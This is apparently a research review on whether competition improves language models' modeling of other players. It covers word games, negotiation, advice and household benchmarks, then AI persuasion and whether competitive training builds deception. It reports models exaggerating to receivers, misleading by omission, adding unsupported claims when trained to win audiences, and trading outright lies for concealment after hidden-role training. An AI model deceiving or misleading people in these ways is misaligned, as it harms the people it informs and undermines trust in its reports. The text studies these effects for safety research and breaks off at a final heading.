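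Simple instructions can sometimes help models use what they know about other parties. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran repeated five-party negotiations in which one party secretly wanted no agreement. The other agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this did not significantly increase agreement until the prompt explained how to use their trust ratings, which raised agreement by up to 23 percentage points. The trade-planning instructions in the car negotiations did not help in the same way, perhaps because discounting one party's objections is easier than planning several moves ahead.

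Stronger models also seem to create more value. When Zhu and colleagues had copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, GPT-5 achieved 96% of the maximum joint gain, compared with 87% for pairs of trained business students and 80% for Claude Opus 4.5. A scaffold that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round raised Claude's result to 90% but GPT-5's only to 97%. Weaker models may lose some of this value through arithmetic errors. In related negotiations, GPT-4.1 calculated its payoffs correctly only 5% of the time, while GPT-5 almost always did.

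But strong models do not always find efficient deals. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which covers 160 buying and selling tasks, GPT-5.4 came within 5% of the efficient limit in only 14.5% of cases. The best model, a version of Claude, did so in 21.2%.

Opponent modeling includes predicting what the other side will do as well as inferring what it wants, which also blurs the line between inference and use. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately in a small model with 4 billion parameters. The model inferred the other side's preferences with 62% accuracy and predicted the response to its own planned move with about 54% accuracy. Prompting it to do both lowered its average negotiation score from 0.454 to 0.353.

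Training was more effective. A version trained on GPT-5.2's negotiating moves scored 0.500, and one trained on the same kind of moves together with GPT-5.2's inferences and predictions scored 0.546. The trained versions that predicted the next action better also negotiated better, but accuracy about preferences had little relationship with the score. Accuracy about preferences varied much less than accuracy about the next action, from about 63% to 71%, so a relationship would have been harder to detect. Even so, the result suggests that a negotiator can know what the other side wants and still not predict the next action well enough to negotiate well.

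Even if the informed sellers in the car negotiations knew exactly what the buyer wanted, they may have misjudged how much the buyer would pay for it. Cosentino and colleagues measured whether agents knew the other side's priorities, but did not ask them to predict how the other side would respond to an offer.

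## Experiments with cooperative and competitive roles in one task

Werewolf, Hanabi and the car negotiations differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rivalry. Changing the payoffs of a small game isolates it better, but the players in those games have few secrets to infer. Some experiments put a partner and a rival in the same task, often with both reading the same message. Others keep the same pair of players and change whether one should help or mislead the other. These experiments bear most directly on the question because they vary the relationship between players while keeping more of the task the same. Some differences remain, and in Decrypto they may account for the whole result.

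### One turn of Decrypto

In the party game Decrypto, teammates exchange coded hints while a rival listens. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted it for three players. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Eve does not know them. Each turn has four steps:

1. Alice draws a secret code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4.
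2. She announces a hint for each digit's keyword, in order, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
3. Bob and Eve separately guess the code.
4. Everyone sees the code and both guesses.

On the first turn, Eve can only pick one of the 24 possible codes at random. Afterwards she knows that "Zeus" was a hint for keyword 3. If a later hint is "lightning", she may connect it with "Zeus" and guess 3 without knowing that the keyword is "thunder".

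Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two correct guesses by Eve, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob will understand and Eve will not.

### The same models as rival and partner

Lupu's team recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the human hints three times with each of several models as Eve or Bob. The table shows how often the human or mixed team won, and the share of codes each player guessed correctly, calculated from the reported totals.

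| Player | Team's wins with this player as Eve | Codes guessed as Eve | Team's wins with this player as Bob | Codes guessed as Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 20% | 22% | 17% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 24% | 7% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 15% | 3% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 12% | 3% | 60% |
| GloVe word vectors | 20% | 14% | 0% | 35% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 40% | 84% |

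DeepSeek-R1 was a much better rival than partner, as measured by win rate. Human teams won 40% of their original games but only 20% against R1. When R1 played Bob, the partner role, the team won two of 30 replays, or about 7%.

R1 guessed a larger share of codes correctly as Bob (66%) than as Eve (24%), however. The order reverses because the rules require only two correct guesses from Eve but allow Bob only one mistake. If turns were independent, a player who guessed 24% of codes would intercept at least two out of eight in 61% of games, while a player who guessed 66% would make at most one mistake in eight turns in only 18% of games.

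The GloVe program also does much better as Eve than as Bob, even though it doesn't model other players. It represents each word as a list of numbers based on how people use the word. As Eve, it compares new hints with the average of past hints for each digit, and as Bob, it matches each hint to the most similar keyword. Human teams won 20% of games against GloVe as Eve, the same as against R1, although R1 intercepted more codes. Teams with GloVe as Bob won no games. A large difference in win rate between the two roles is therefore weak evidence that competition leads language models to model their opponents.

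People also played only as Bob, where they did better than every model, so R1 could be just as far behind them in Eve's role. With only ten games, the drop from 40% to 20% is a drop from four wins to two, and when Llama replayed its own role as Eve, the human win rate rose from 40% to 47% by chance.

### Different information and different demands

Bob knows the keywords and Eve does not, which gives him a large advantage. But his role can also require deeper modeling, as Lupu and colleagues show with a formula for interpreting hints. Suppose the hints fit two codes equally well. Judging by past hints, Eve would guess the first code 60% of the time and the second 10%. Alice wants to avoid interception, so she is less likely to have chosen these hints for the first code. In the simplest version of the formula, Bob weights each code by the chance that Eve will miss it, which is 0.4 for the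 first and 0.9 for the second. He should give the second code a probability of 0.9 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 69%. This is second-order theory of mind, because Bob must estimate what Alice thinks Eve will think.

Alice also wrote her hints for a particular human partner. In one of the paper's examples, she gives "clone" as a hint for "star", because programmers can both clone and star a project on GitHub. A hint like that depends on background the two players share, which a model that replaces Bob later may lack. In a real game, Alice could notice that Bob had misunderstood and choose plainer hints, but in the replays she had already adjusted to the human Bob's guesses and could not react to the model's mistakes.

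A model can perform very differently in two roles even when both are competitive. In hide-and-seek, both players see the same history, but when Xie and colleagues matched their trained Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-5.4, the Qwen model gained 1.9 points per match as seeker and lost 14.7 as hider. Decrypto's roles differ in many more ways, so the performance gap between them may have nothing to do with cooperation or competition.

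### Predicting the eavesdropper

Alice's forecasts are better evidence than the win rates. After a model playing Alice had chosen its hints, Lupu's team asked it to predict Eve's guess. Eve intercepted about 52% of codes, but all the models except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would intercept the code on nearly every turn, including the first, when she has no basis for a guess. The result was the same when the prompt stressed that Eve did not know the keywords.

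These models evidently assumed that a rival knew what they knew, much as Qwen3-4B did with its Hanabi partner. They also failed to act on their forecasts, even though a player who expects an interception should look for less obvious hints.

Scoring only exact matches would hide this error. A model that always predicts Eve will guess the true code would be right whenever Eve intercepts, which is about 52% of the time. Llama scored lower than the other models on this measure, even though it was the only one to account for the fact that Eve could only guess at random on the first turn.

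In another test, models playing Eve first guessed the keywords. They then saw the real ones and had to predict what a second interceptor would have guessed without seeing them. Most models recognized that the second interceptor would not know the real keywords, but they reproduced their own earlier guess at most 10% of the time. Matching the earlier guess is a strict standard, since a model could understand that the other player doesn't know the keywords and still name different wrong words.

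In this experiment, the models, all from 2025 or earlier, were poor at predicting a rival. Alice was not asked to predict Bob's guesses, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have predicted a partner any better.

### One message for an ally and an adversary

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) uses a newer word game to test how well models tailor a single message to two listeners. In each of its 1,394 cases, a model sees 10 to 12 words from one category, with one marked as secret, and writes a message of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret must pick this message out from among five decoys, and an adversary who does not know the secret must infer it. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" is a good message because an ally will think of a magician's hat, while an adversary may not.

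Both listeners' scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for certainty. A good message has a high ally score and a low adversary score. Each message's combined score is the ally's score multiplied by 100% minus the adversary's score, so a message with an ally score of 90 and an adversary score of 30 gets 90% × 70%, or 63. The table shows averages.

| Source of the message | Ally | Adversary | Combined |
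|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |

Most of the models informed the ally well but gave away far too much to the adversary. Simply paraphrasing the category's name earned a higher combined score than Claude, GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason first raised the ally's score to 84 and the adversary's to 68, so the combined score barely changed.

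The models did better with their partner than against their rival, which appears to be the opposite of Decrypto's win rates, but the ally's task is easy. The decoys describe the category and were not based on the secret, so almost any message about the secret stands out. A plain synonym for the secret scored 76 with the ally, and a model can write one without thinking about what the ally knows, whereas to hide the secret it has to consider what the adversary could infer.

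Language models also played both listeners, the ally and the adversary. They matched the most common human answer in 89% of cases as the ally but 67% as the adversary, so the adversary's scores are less reliable.

### A conflict of interest that grows

An advice-giving task changes the relationship more gradually and keeps everything else the same. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a number between 0 and 1 and had it send a message to a receiver who wanted to act on the true number. The model's payoff was highest if the receiver's action exceeded the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias. The two are partners when the bias is 0, and their interests conflict more as it rises to 0.12.

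In theory, conflict should make messages vaguer. If the receiver believed precise numbers, the model would exaggerate them, so the receiver should not trust them. Broad statements can still be credible. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative credible strategy is to say only whether the number is below or above 0.26. A receiver told "below" should choose the midpoint of that range, 0.13, and one told "above" should choose 0.63. A model that sees exactly 0.26 does best if the receiver chooses 0.38, which is equally far from 0.13 and 0.63, so it gains nothing by misreporting the range.

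The models used a simpler strategy of reporting the true number plus the bias. With a true number of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, they would typically say 0.52. This pattern held across eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and telling them to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

Adding the bias is the best response to a receiver who believes every number, but it does not account for a receiver who expects exaggeration. In the experiment, the receiver was a statistical program that had learned from each model's messages and could subtract the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

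The models were not necessarily reasoning badly, however, because against that receiver the average penalty for a constant exaggeration is 0.12², or about 0.014, compared with about 0.050 for the two-range strategy. When the prompt gave the number of ranges the theory calls for, the four reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, and the other four almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore produce the more strategic messages with a hint, but they did not do so when given only a conflict of interest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot show what the models would do where vague messages are the better strategy.

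### Shared goals and private goals in a household

Partners can also have separate interests without becoming rivals. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of language models in a simulated house where each agent could enter only some rooms, knew different facts and could send only a few messages. In the cooperative tasks, all the agents had the same goal. In the mixed-motive tasks, each also had a private goal. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could solve when they knew all the secrets, so failures should come mostly from trouble handling differences in what each agent knew.

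The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The hard set contains more tasks modeled on earlier failures.

| Model | Standard, cooperative | Standard, mixed-motive | Hard, cooperative | Hard, mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 53.0% | 22.2% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini-Flash | 43.9% | 40.7% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 13.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 13.6% | 11.1% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
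| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.6% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 9.3% |

On the standard tasks, six of the seven models did better when their goals were fully shared, but only Gemini-Pro's gap is large. On the hard tasks, four did better with private goals and three with shared ones, but these differences rest on very few successes. Each set has 150 tasks, but the percentages and margins of error imply that the comparison used only 22 cooperative and 18 mixed-motive tasks from each, with three attempts per task. Kimi's apparent advantage on the hard mixed-motive tasks comes from five successes in 54 attempts, compared with two in 66 on the hard cooperative tasks. Technical problems also left some attempts by the last three models in the table incomplete, and the researchers counted these as failures.

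After each attempt, the researchers asked agents what another agent knew, for example what state it thought the fridge was in. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy on the hard tasks was 46% with shared goals and 44% with private ones, and on the standard tasks it was 23% and 14%. The comparison is imperfect because the questions varied from task to task, but these results provide no evidence that agents pay closer attention to what others know when goals are private.

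Agents tend to fail in different ways in the two kinds of task. In cooperative failures, a useful fact usually does not reach the agent who needs it. One agent knew which cabinet was the target but said so only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. Another opened a fridge and never told the teammates who needed to know.

In mixed-motive tasks, an agent also has to decide whether to share a fact. Some agents announced their private goals immediately, which let other players block them. Others pursued their private goals so eagerly that they damaged the shared plan. Both errors suggest that the agents did not consider how others would respond, but an agent that put too much weight on its own goal would behave similarly.

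Juneja and colleagues say the private goals do not directly conflict with the shared one, and their benchmark has no fully adversarial tasks. An automated process also wrote the two kinds of task separately and judged them partly by different criteria. Comparing the scores therefore contrasts pursuing one goal with pursuing two at once, and does not test whether models predict rivals better than partners.

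### Helping or misleading about a hidden reward

The MOSAIC benchmark switches a player from partner to rival. In *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026), two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. Only the informed agent knows which one. The uninformed agent has to work it out from the informed agent's movements, gaze, facial expressions and answers to three questions. The box that opens after ten rounds is the one the uninformed agent came closer to.

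In cooperative trials, both agents earn a point if that box holds the reward and lose one if it does not. The competitive trials are zero-sum. The information, room and actions stay the same, so this is a much closer comparison than Decrypto. The researchers also told the informed agent either to act on its own preferences or to consider and influence what the other agent believed. Each model played both agents in 200 trials, 50 for each of the four combinations of payoff and instruction.

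The researchers expected the uninformed agent to find the reward in every condition except the one in which a rival deliberately misleads it. None of the 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text, produced the expected outcome significantly more than half the time in any condition. Switching between cooperation and competition changed how often five of the models showed facial expressions and where a sixth directed its gaze, but it did not significantly change the outcome for any model.

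The models performed so poorly that a difference had little chance of appearing (a floor effect), so the lack of one does not show that they understand partners and rivals equally well. LLaVA-7B never produced the expected outcome in 200 trials, and in most of them its uninformed agent favored neither box. Other models kept going to the same side of the room wherever the reward was. In one cooperative trial, a Qwen model correctly told its partner that the reward was in the light box, and the partner acknowledged the message but then stepped toward the dark box.

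The outcome is harder to interpret when one model plays both agents. In cooperative trials, InternVL-14B's informed agent moved and looked toward the reward fairly consistently, but its uninformed agent did not follow, so the outcome did not reflect the informed agent's good guidance. When deception is the expected outcome, an uninformed agent that saw through its rival would lower the model's score.

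After InternVL-8B was trained to imitate a system that did well at the task, it produced the expected outcome in only 30% of trials in one cooperative condition. In the condition with deliberate deception, its score rose from about 40% before training to a reported 70%. These results do not establish a competitive advantage, because an uninformed agent that went to the wrong box about 70% of the time, whether or not anyone tried to deceive it, would produce both figures.

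PCM-LLM, the system it imitated, tracks beliefs in a separate component that its designers specified by hand. PCM-LLM produced the expected outcome in 84% to 92% of trials in three conditions and in 70% of trials in the condition with deliberate deception, so the task is solvable. Yan and colleagues did not test people, closed models or any model above 15 billion parameters, and much larger models might well do better.

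### Rivalry or missing information?

These experiments do not support the idea that language models generally model rivals better than partners. The gap in Decrypto's win rates that seems to favor the competitive role also appears with a program that models no other players. Messages in Avsian and Heck's game worked better for partners than against rivals, and the household tasks show either a modest cooperative advantage or no clear difference.

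What the other player knows may explain these results better than whose side that player is on. In both word games, the partner knows the secret and the rival does not. A model that assumes everyone knows what it knows will seldom hurt an informed partner, but it will misjudge an uninformed rival. In the household tasks, the partners lack information, and the models failed to tell them what they needed to know. If this explanation is right, the models are poor at modeling what other players don't know, whichever side those players are on. It also fits the errors in Hanabi, but it remains a conjecture because neither word game includes an uninformed partner or an informed rival.

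The reward task and the advice task avoid this problem because the other player has the same limited knowledge as a partner and as a rival. However, the small models in the reward task barely functioned, and the advice task measured what models said rather than how well they predicted the receiver.

None of these comparisons shows whether training on competition builds a stronger ability to model other players. Lupu's team did test a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on theory-of-mind material, and it did worse than the original in both Decrypto roles.

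*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan et al., 2026) is the closest attempt to train on both kinds of game. In the cooperative game, a speaker names features of an object until a listener can identify it. In the competitive game, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word before the defender works out what it is. The training method accounts for how the other player's learning will respond to changes in the model, and it improved two models' strategic reasoning, including in games outside the training set. But the two training games have different rules and rewards, and the competitive game supplied 9,000 dialogues for reinforcement learning, while the cooperative game supplied 3,000. If one game produced better opponent modeling than the other, competition would therefore be only one of several possible reasons.

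## What the evidence implies for deception

If competition made language models better at modeling other people, the main safety concern would be deception. The argument has four steps:

1. To deceive someone on purpose, a model has to predict what that person will believe.
2. Competition draws out this ability more than cooperation does.
3. Tests in cooperative settings will therefore understate how well a model can deceive.
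4. When companies use the model in markets and negotiations, it will deceive people more effectively than the tests suggested.

Deliberate deception requires some expectation about what the listener will believe, but it can be very simple. Someone selling a car with a bad engine can tell every buyer that the car has never needed repairs. The seller needs to model a particular buyer only if that buyer might recognize the lie, as a mechanic would.

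There is little evidence that competition makes language models better at modeling other players. The experiments with cooperative and competitive roles in the same task found no general advantage in modeling rivals, so they give no reason to think that cooperative tests understate this ability.

Models could still deceive more in deployment than in testing, simply because competition can reward deception. In the advice-giving experiment, models exaggerated when their payoffs favored it. A test where lying gains the model nothing would miss this behavior, even if the model understood partners and rivals equally well.

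Honest communication also depends on modeling other players, so better modeling is not harmful in itself. A Hanabi player uses second-order theory of mind when they name a card's number because naming its color would mislead a partner. A liar can use the same reasoning to choose a statement that will mislead.

Lying in a game is weak evidence that a model would lie elsewhere. A Werewolf player who is secretly a wolf and says "I'm a villager" is following rules that everyone at the table has agreed to. The lie shows that the model can play the role, but not that it would lie to a customer. Games matter more as evidence about deception if training on them changes how a model behaves outside them.

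### Persuading people without modeling them

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion depends on modeling the listener. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine of the proposals' effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. If the target learns a particular two of those four, it will switch to the persuader's choice, but if it learns all four, it will prefer a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to mislead by omission, and which effects to leave out depends on what the target knows and values.

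In one condition the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values, and in the other it had to ask about or infer them. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, had to find out | People, had to find out | o3, told | People, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
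| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 could use the program's knowledge and values when told them, but when it had to find them out, it did no better than disclosing facts at random, which would persuade the program less than 10% of the time. With people playing assigned values, o3 succeeded about half the time while asking almost no questions. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same disclosures would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games.

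o3's success at persuading people does not mean it tricked them. Some people volunteered what they wanted. People could also accept the persuader's choice when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program always kept its original preference. In the role-playing games, people never ended up with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen.

The 94% figure suggests that knowing a person's values can help a persuader a lot, but it comes from only 18 games. The difference between o3's two conditions was also not statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

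### How much tailoring adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of personal information directly in larger experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others were also trained on personal details such as age and party.

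Tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, about a twentieth of the 9.4 points that the average condition in the study moved them. No tailoring method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

Every model could read the person's replies and adapt to them, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of additional information, not the full value of modeling the listener. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering the person's particular objections, and some from presenting more arguments.

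Other studies have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading its listeners than human persuaders without it. But the persuader and the information both changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so acting on a mistaken model of the listener can be less persuasive than using no model at all.

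AI seems to persuade better than people largely because it provides more information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human writing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the limit also made people feel less understood, so it may have affected more than the amount of information.

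In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive methods tended to make models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. These inaccuracies may be mistakes rather than lies, but they show that a model can mislead many people without predicting what any one of them will believe.

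Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent information did not make it more persuasive. This is a weak test of whether falsehood helps, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Moloch's Bargain: training to win an audience

A model could also become more deceptive because training rewards whatever wins people over. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay faithful to a source text. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who chose between two messages at a time.

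One training method had the model imitate the winning messages. The other also trained it to predict what audience members thought of both messages. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% would mean no improvement. It also shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or for figures missing from the source (in elections and social media).

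| Domain and model | Win rate, winning messages only | Win rate, also predicting thoughts | Flagged before training | Flagged, winning messages only | Flagged, also predicting thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
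| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Flagged content increased in five of the six rows. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 to 49 flagged posts out of 1,024. With the second method, Qwen's flagged sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The disinformation check is also crude, because it flags any added number, even a true one.

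The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from Llama trained only on winning messages with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from Llama also trained to predict thoughts. Its election figures combine results from two different models.

Better modeling of the audience probably does not explain the increases in deceptive content, which occurred even when the model had no training in predicting thoughts. Adding that training led to more flagged content in three rows, less in two and the same amount in one. The writer also never learned who would read a message, so it could not tailor a lie to an individual. But El and Zou did not measure how well either version predicted the audience, so the comparison cannot rule out a role for modeling.

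A reward for winning is a simpler explanation. The audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the source, so an appealing false claim carried no penalty. But false claims did not always explain the wins. On social media, Llama won more often after training while adding fewer unsupported figures. When the audience was described by age, sex, education, location and income instead of by biographies, the models still improved, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase on average. Comparing the win rates of similar messages with and without false claims would show more directly whether the audience rewarded those claims.

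### SPIRAL and mixed training

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead on 25,000 example games from a stronger model raised the average to 39.7%. Models with more prior training gained less from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, gained 2.0 percentage points.

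The training also raised Qwen's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Truth and Deception, a game it had not practiced, from 49.6% to 84.0%. This gain may not show that zero-sum training builds deception. A version trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no hidden information and no need to talk, won 79.9% of its games, and an ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen won 75.5% without any of this game training.

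The untrained base model also won 0.2% of games of Pig Dice, while every trained version won more than 97%. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to follow instructions and play games properly rather than from learning to deceive.

Liu and colleagues left cooperative games for future work. Later projects, including Foresight Optimization and MARSHAL, have trained models on both competitive and cooperative games, and MARSHAL improved play in games outside its training set. But better play after mixed training does not show whether models learned more about deception from the competitive games than from the cooperative ones.

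### Does deception carry over from games?

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for deception outside the games they used for training. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning players in three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for winning. Its win rate against Gemma-3-27B in these games rose from 33% before training to 57% after imitation and 81% after 180 rounds of reinforcement learning.

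As a hidden player, the model accused people it knew to be innocent in 22% of its statements after imitation and 40% after 240 rounds. The share of its statements that it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. He et al. suggest that the model came to prefer accusations that the game record could not disprove.

The same shift appeared in AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has an incentive to hide negative information. The model told outright falsehoods in 62% of dialogues before training, 47% after imitation training and 31% after 240 rounds of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, partial lies, such as concealment and vague answers, rose from 27% to 45%, so the combined share barely changed, from 74% to 76%. Competitive training changed how the model deceived much more than how often it did so. A test that counted only false statements would wrongly show a large improvement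 in honesty.

The model's improvement at deception did not carry over to a new opponent. When it was a hidden player, its win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma, its training opponent, but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never faced. When it was looking for hidden players, its win rate rose by about 16 percentage points against both. Uncovering roles therefore carried over better than hiding them, although earlier studies often found hiding a role easier.

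Language models can also learn to read other players and to influence them through separate rewards, so learning to read players need not make a model try to mislead them. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying hidden teams in Avalon and raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. Other rewards taught models to sway votes. Rewarding only wins gave unreliable results. He and colleagues did find gains from that approach, perhaps because their model had first learned to play by imitation.

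### What would show that competition builds deception

The evidence lacks a comparison between copies of one model trained on the same task with different rewards. For example, the model could describe a used car to a buyer, who then estimates the car's value. One copy would be rewarded most when the estimate is correct. A second would be rewarded more the higher the estimate is. A third would have the same incentive as the second but would lose more for a misleading description than it could gain from it. The penalty would have to cover omissions and vague answers as well as false statements, or the training might teach the model to deceive in ways the penalty doesn't cover.

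Researchers would then test the copies with unfamiliar buyers and in tasks with no assigned role or instruction to deceive. They would measure how well each copy predicts what people will believe, how well it can mislead them when asked, and how often it misleads them without being asked.

If the copy rewarded for high estimates deceived more but forecast no better than the cooperative copy, the likely cause would be the reward for deception. If the competitive copy forecast better but was just as honest, competition would have improved its forecasting without making it more deceptive. The results would support the original argument only if the competitive copy both forecast better and used those forecasts to deceive. Researchers could test whether it used them by replacing its forecasts with less accurate ones and checking whether its deception became less effective.

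## How to design a fair comparison

Werewolf and Hanabi differ in much more than whether the players compete, so a higher score in Hanabi doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands partners better than rivals. For example, a model might win 40% of its Werewolf games as a villager and average 15 of the 25 points, or 60%, in Hanabi.

| | Werewolf | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| What a player must work out | Who the wolves are and what others suspect | Which cards they hold and what a hint means |
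| Talk | Open discussion | Hints that name one color or number |
| Memory | Who accused, defended and voted for whom | What past hints have ruled out for each card |
| Probable training data | Stories and transcripts of people lying and accusing | Strategy guides and published conventions |
| Score | Win or lose | 0 to 25 points |
| Copies of the model in every seat | Rivals improve along with the model | Partners share the model's habits |

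The two scores have no common baseline. Villagers who vote at random win about 23% of eight-player games without special roles, so a 40% win rate is well above chance. Experienced people score about 18 to 23 in Hanabi, so a score of 15 is mediocre. Judged by these different standards, the same model looks better at the competitive game. Changing the scaffold can also move a Hanabi score by two or three points.

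When copies of one model fill every seat, switching to a better model may not change the villagers' win rate in Werewolf, because both the villagers and the wolves play better. But in Hanabi, every improvement raises the shared score.

A model's familiarity with a game can affect its play even when the rules stay the same. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers started with the prisoner's dilemma under its usual name, then described it neutrally, rescaled the payoffs, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". One model's tendency to defect depended more on recognizing the named game than on calculating from the payoffs.

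### When other players make errors

A score also depends on how the game software handles invalid moves. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyzes a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right words from a board. The other two games were a three-player prisoner's dilemma and Secret Mafia, a version of Werewolf. The table shows the final stage.

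| Game | What happens after an invalid move | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then a forfeit | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The software substitutes "cooperate" | None recorded |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | The software corrects some errors; others lead to a forfeit after one retry | 50.3% |

The top Secret Mafia agent in the small-model division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. In 61 of those games, an opponent's error ended play. These games lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a full game should take 8 to 12. The organizers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly rewarded agents for surviving other agents' errors. The lack of recorded errors in the prisoner's dilemma is also partly an artifact of replacing badly formatted moves with cooperation,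 which makes an agent that cannot follow the format look cooperative.

Another player's errors raise a model's score in competitive games and lower it in cooperative ones. Suppose a model never makes an invalid move, the other player makes a game-ending one in 20% of games, and the model succeeds in half of the rest. Against a rival, it wins 20% + 0.5 × 80%, or 60%. With a partner, it succeeds in only 0.5 × 80%, or 40%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the other player's invalid moves, not from any difference in modeling.

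The organizers recommend reporting error-free games separately, along with how often each side forfeits and how well agents do in each role. Looking only at error-free games is only a partial remedy, because long or confusing games probably produce more errors and would be excluded more often.

### Predicting a player and adapting to one

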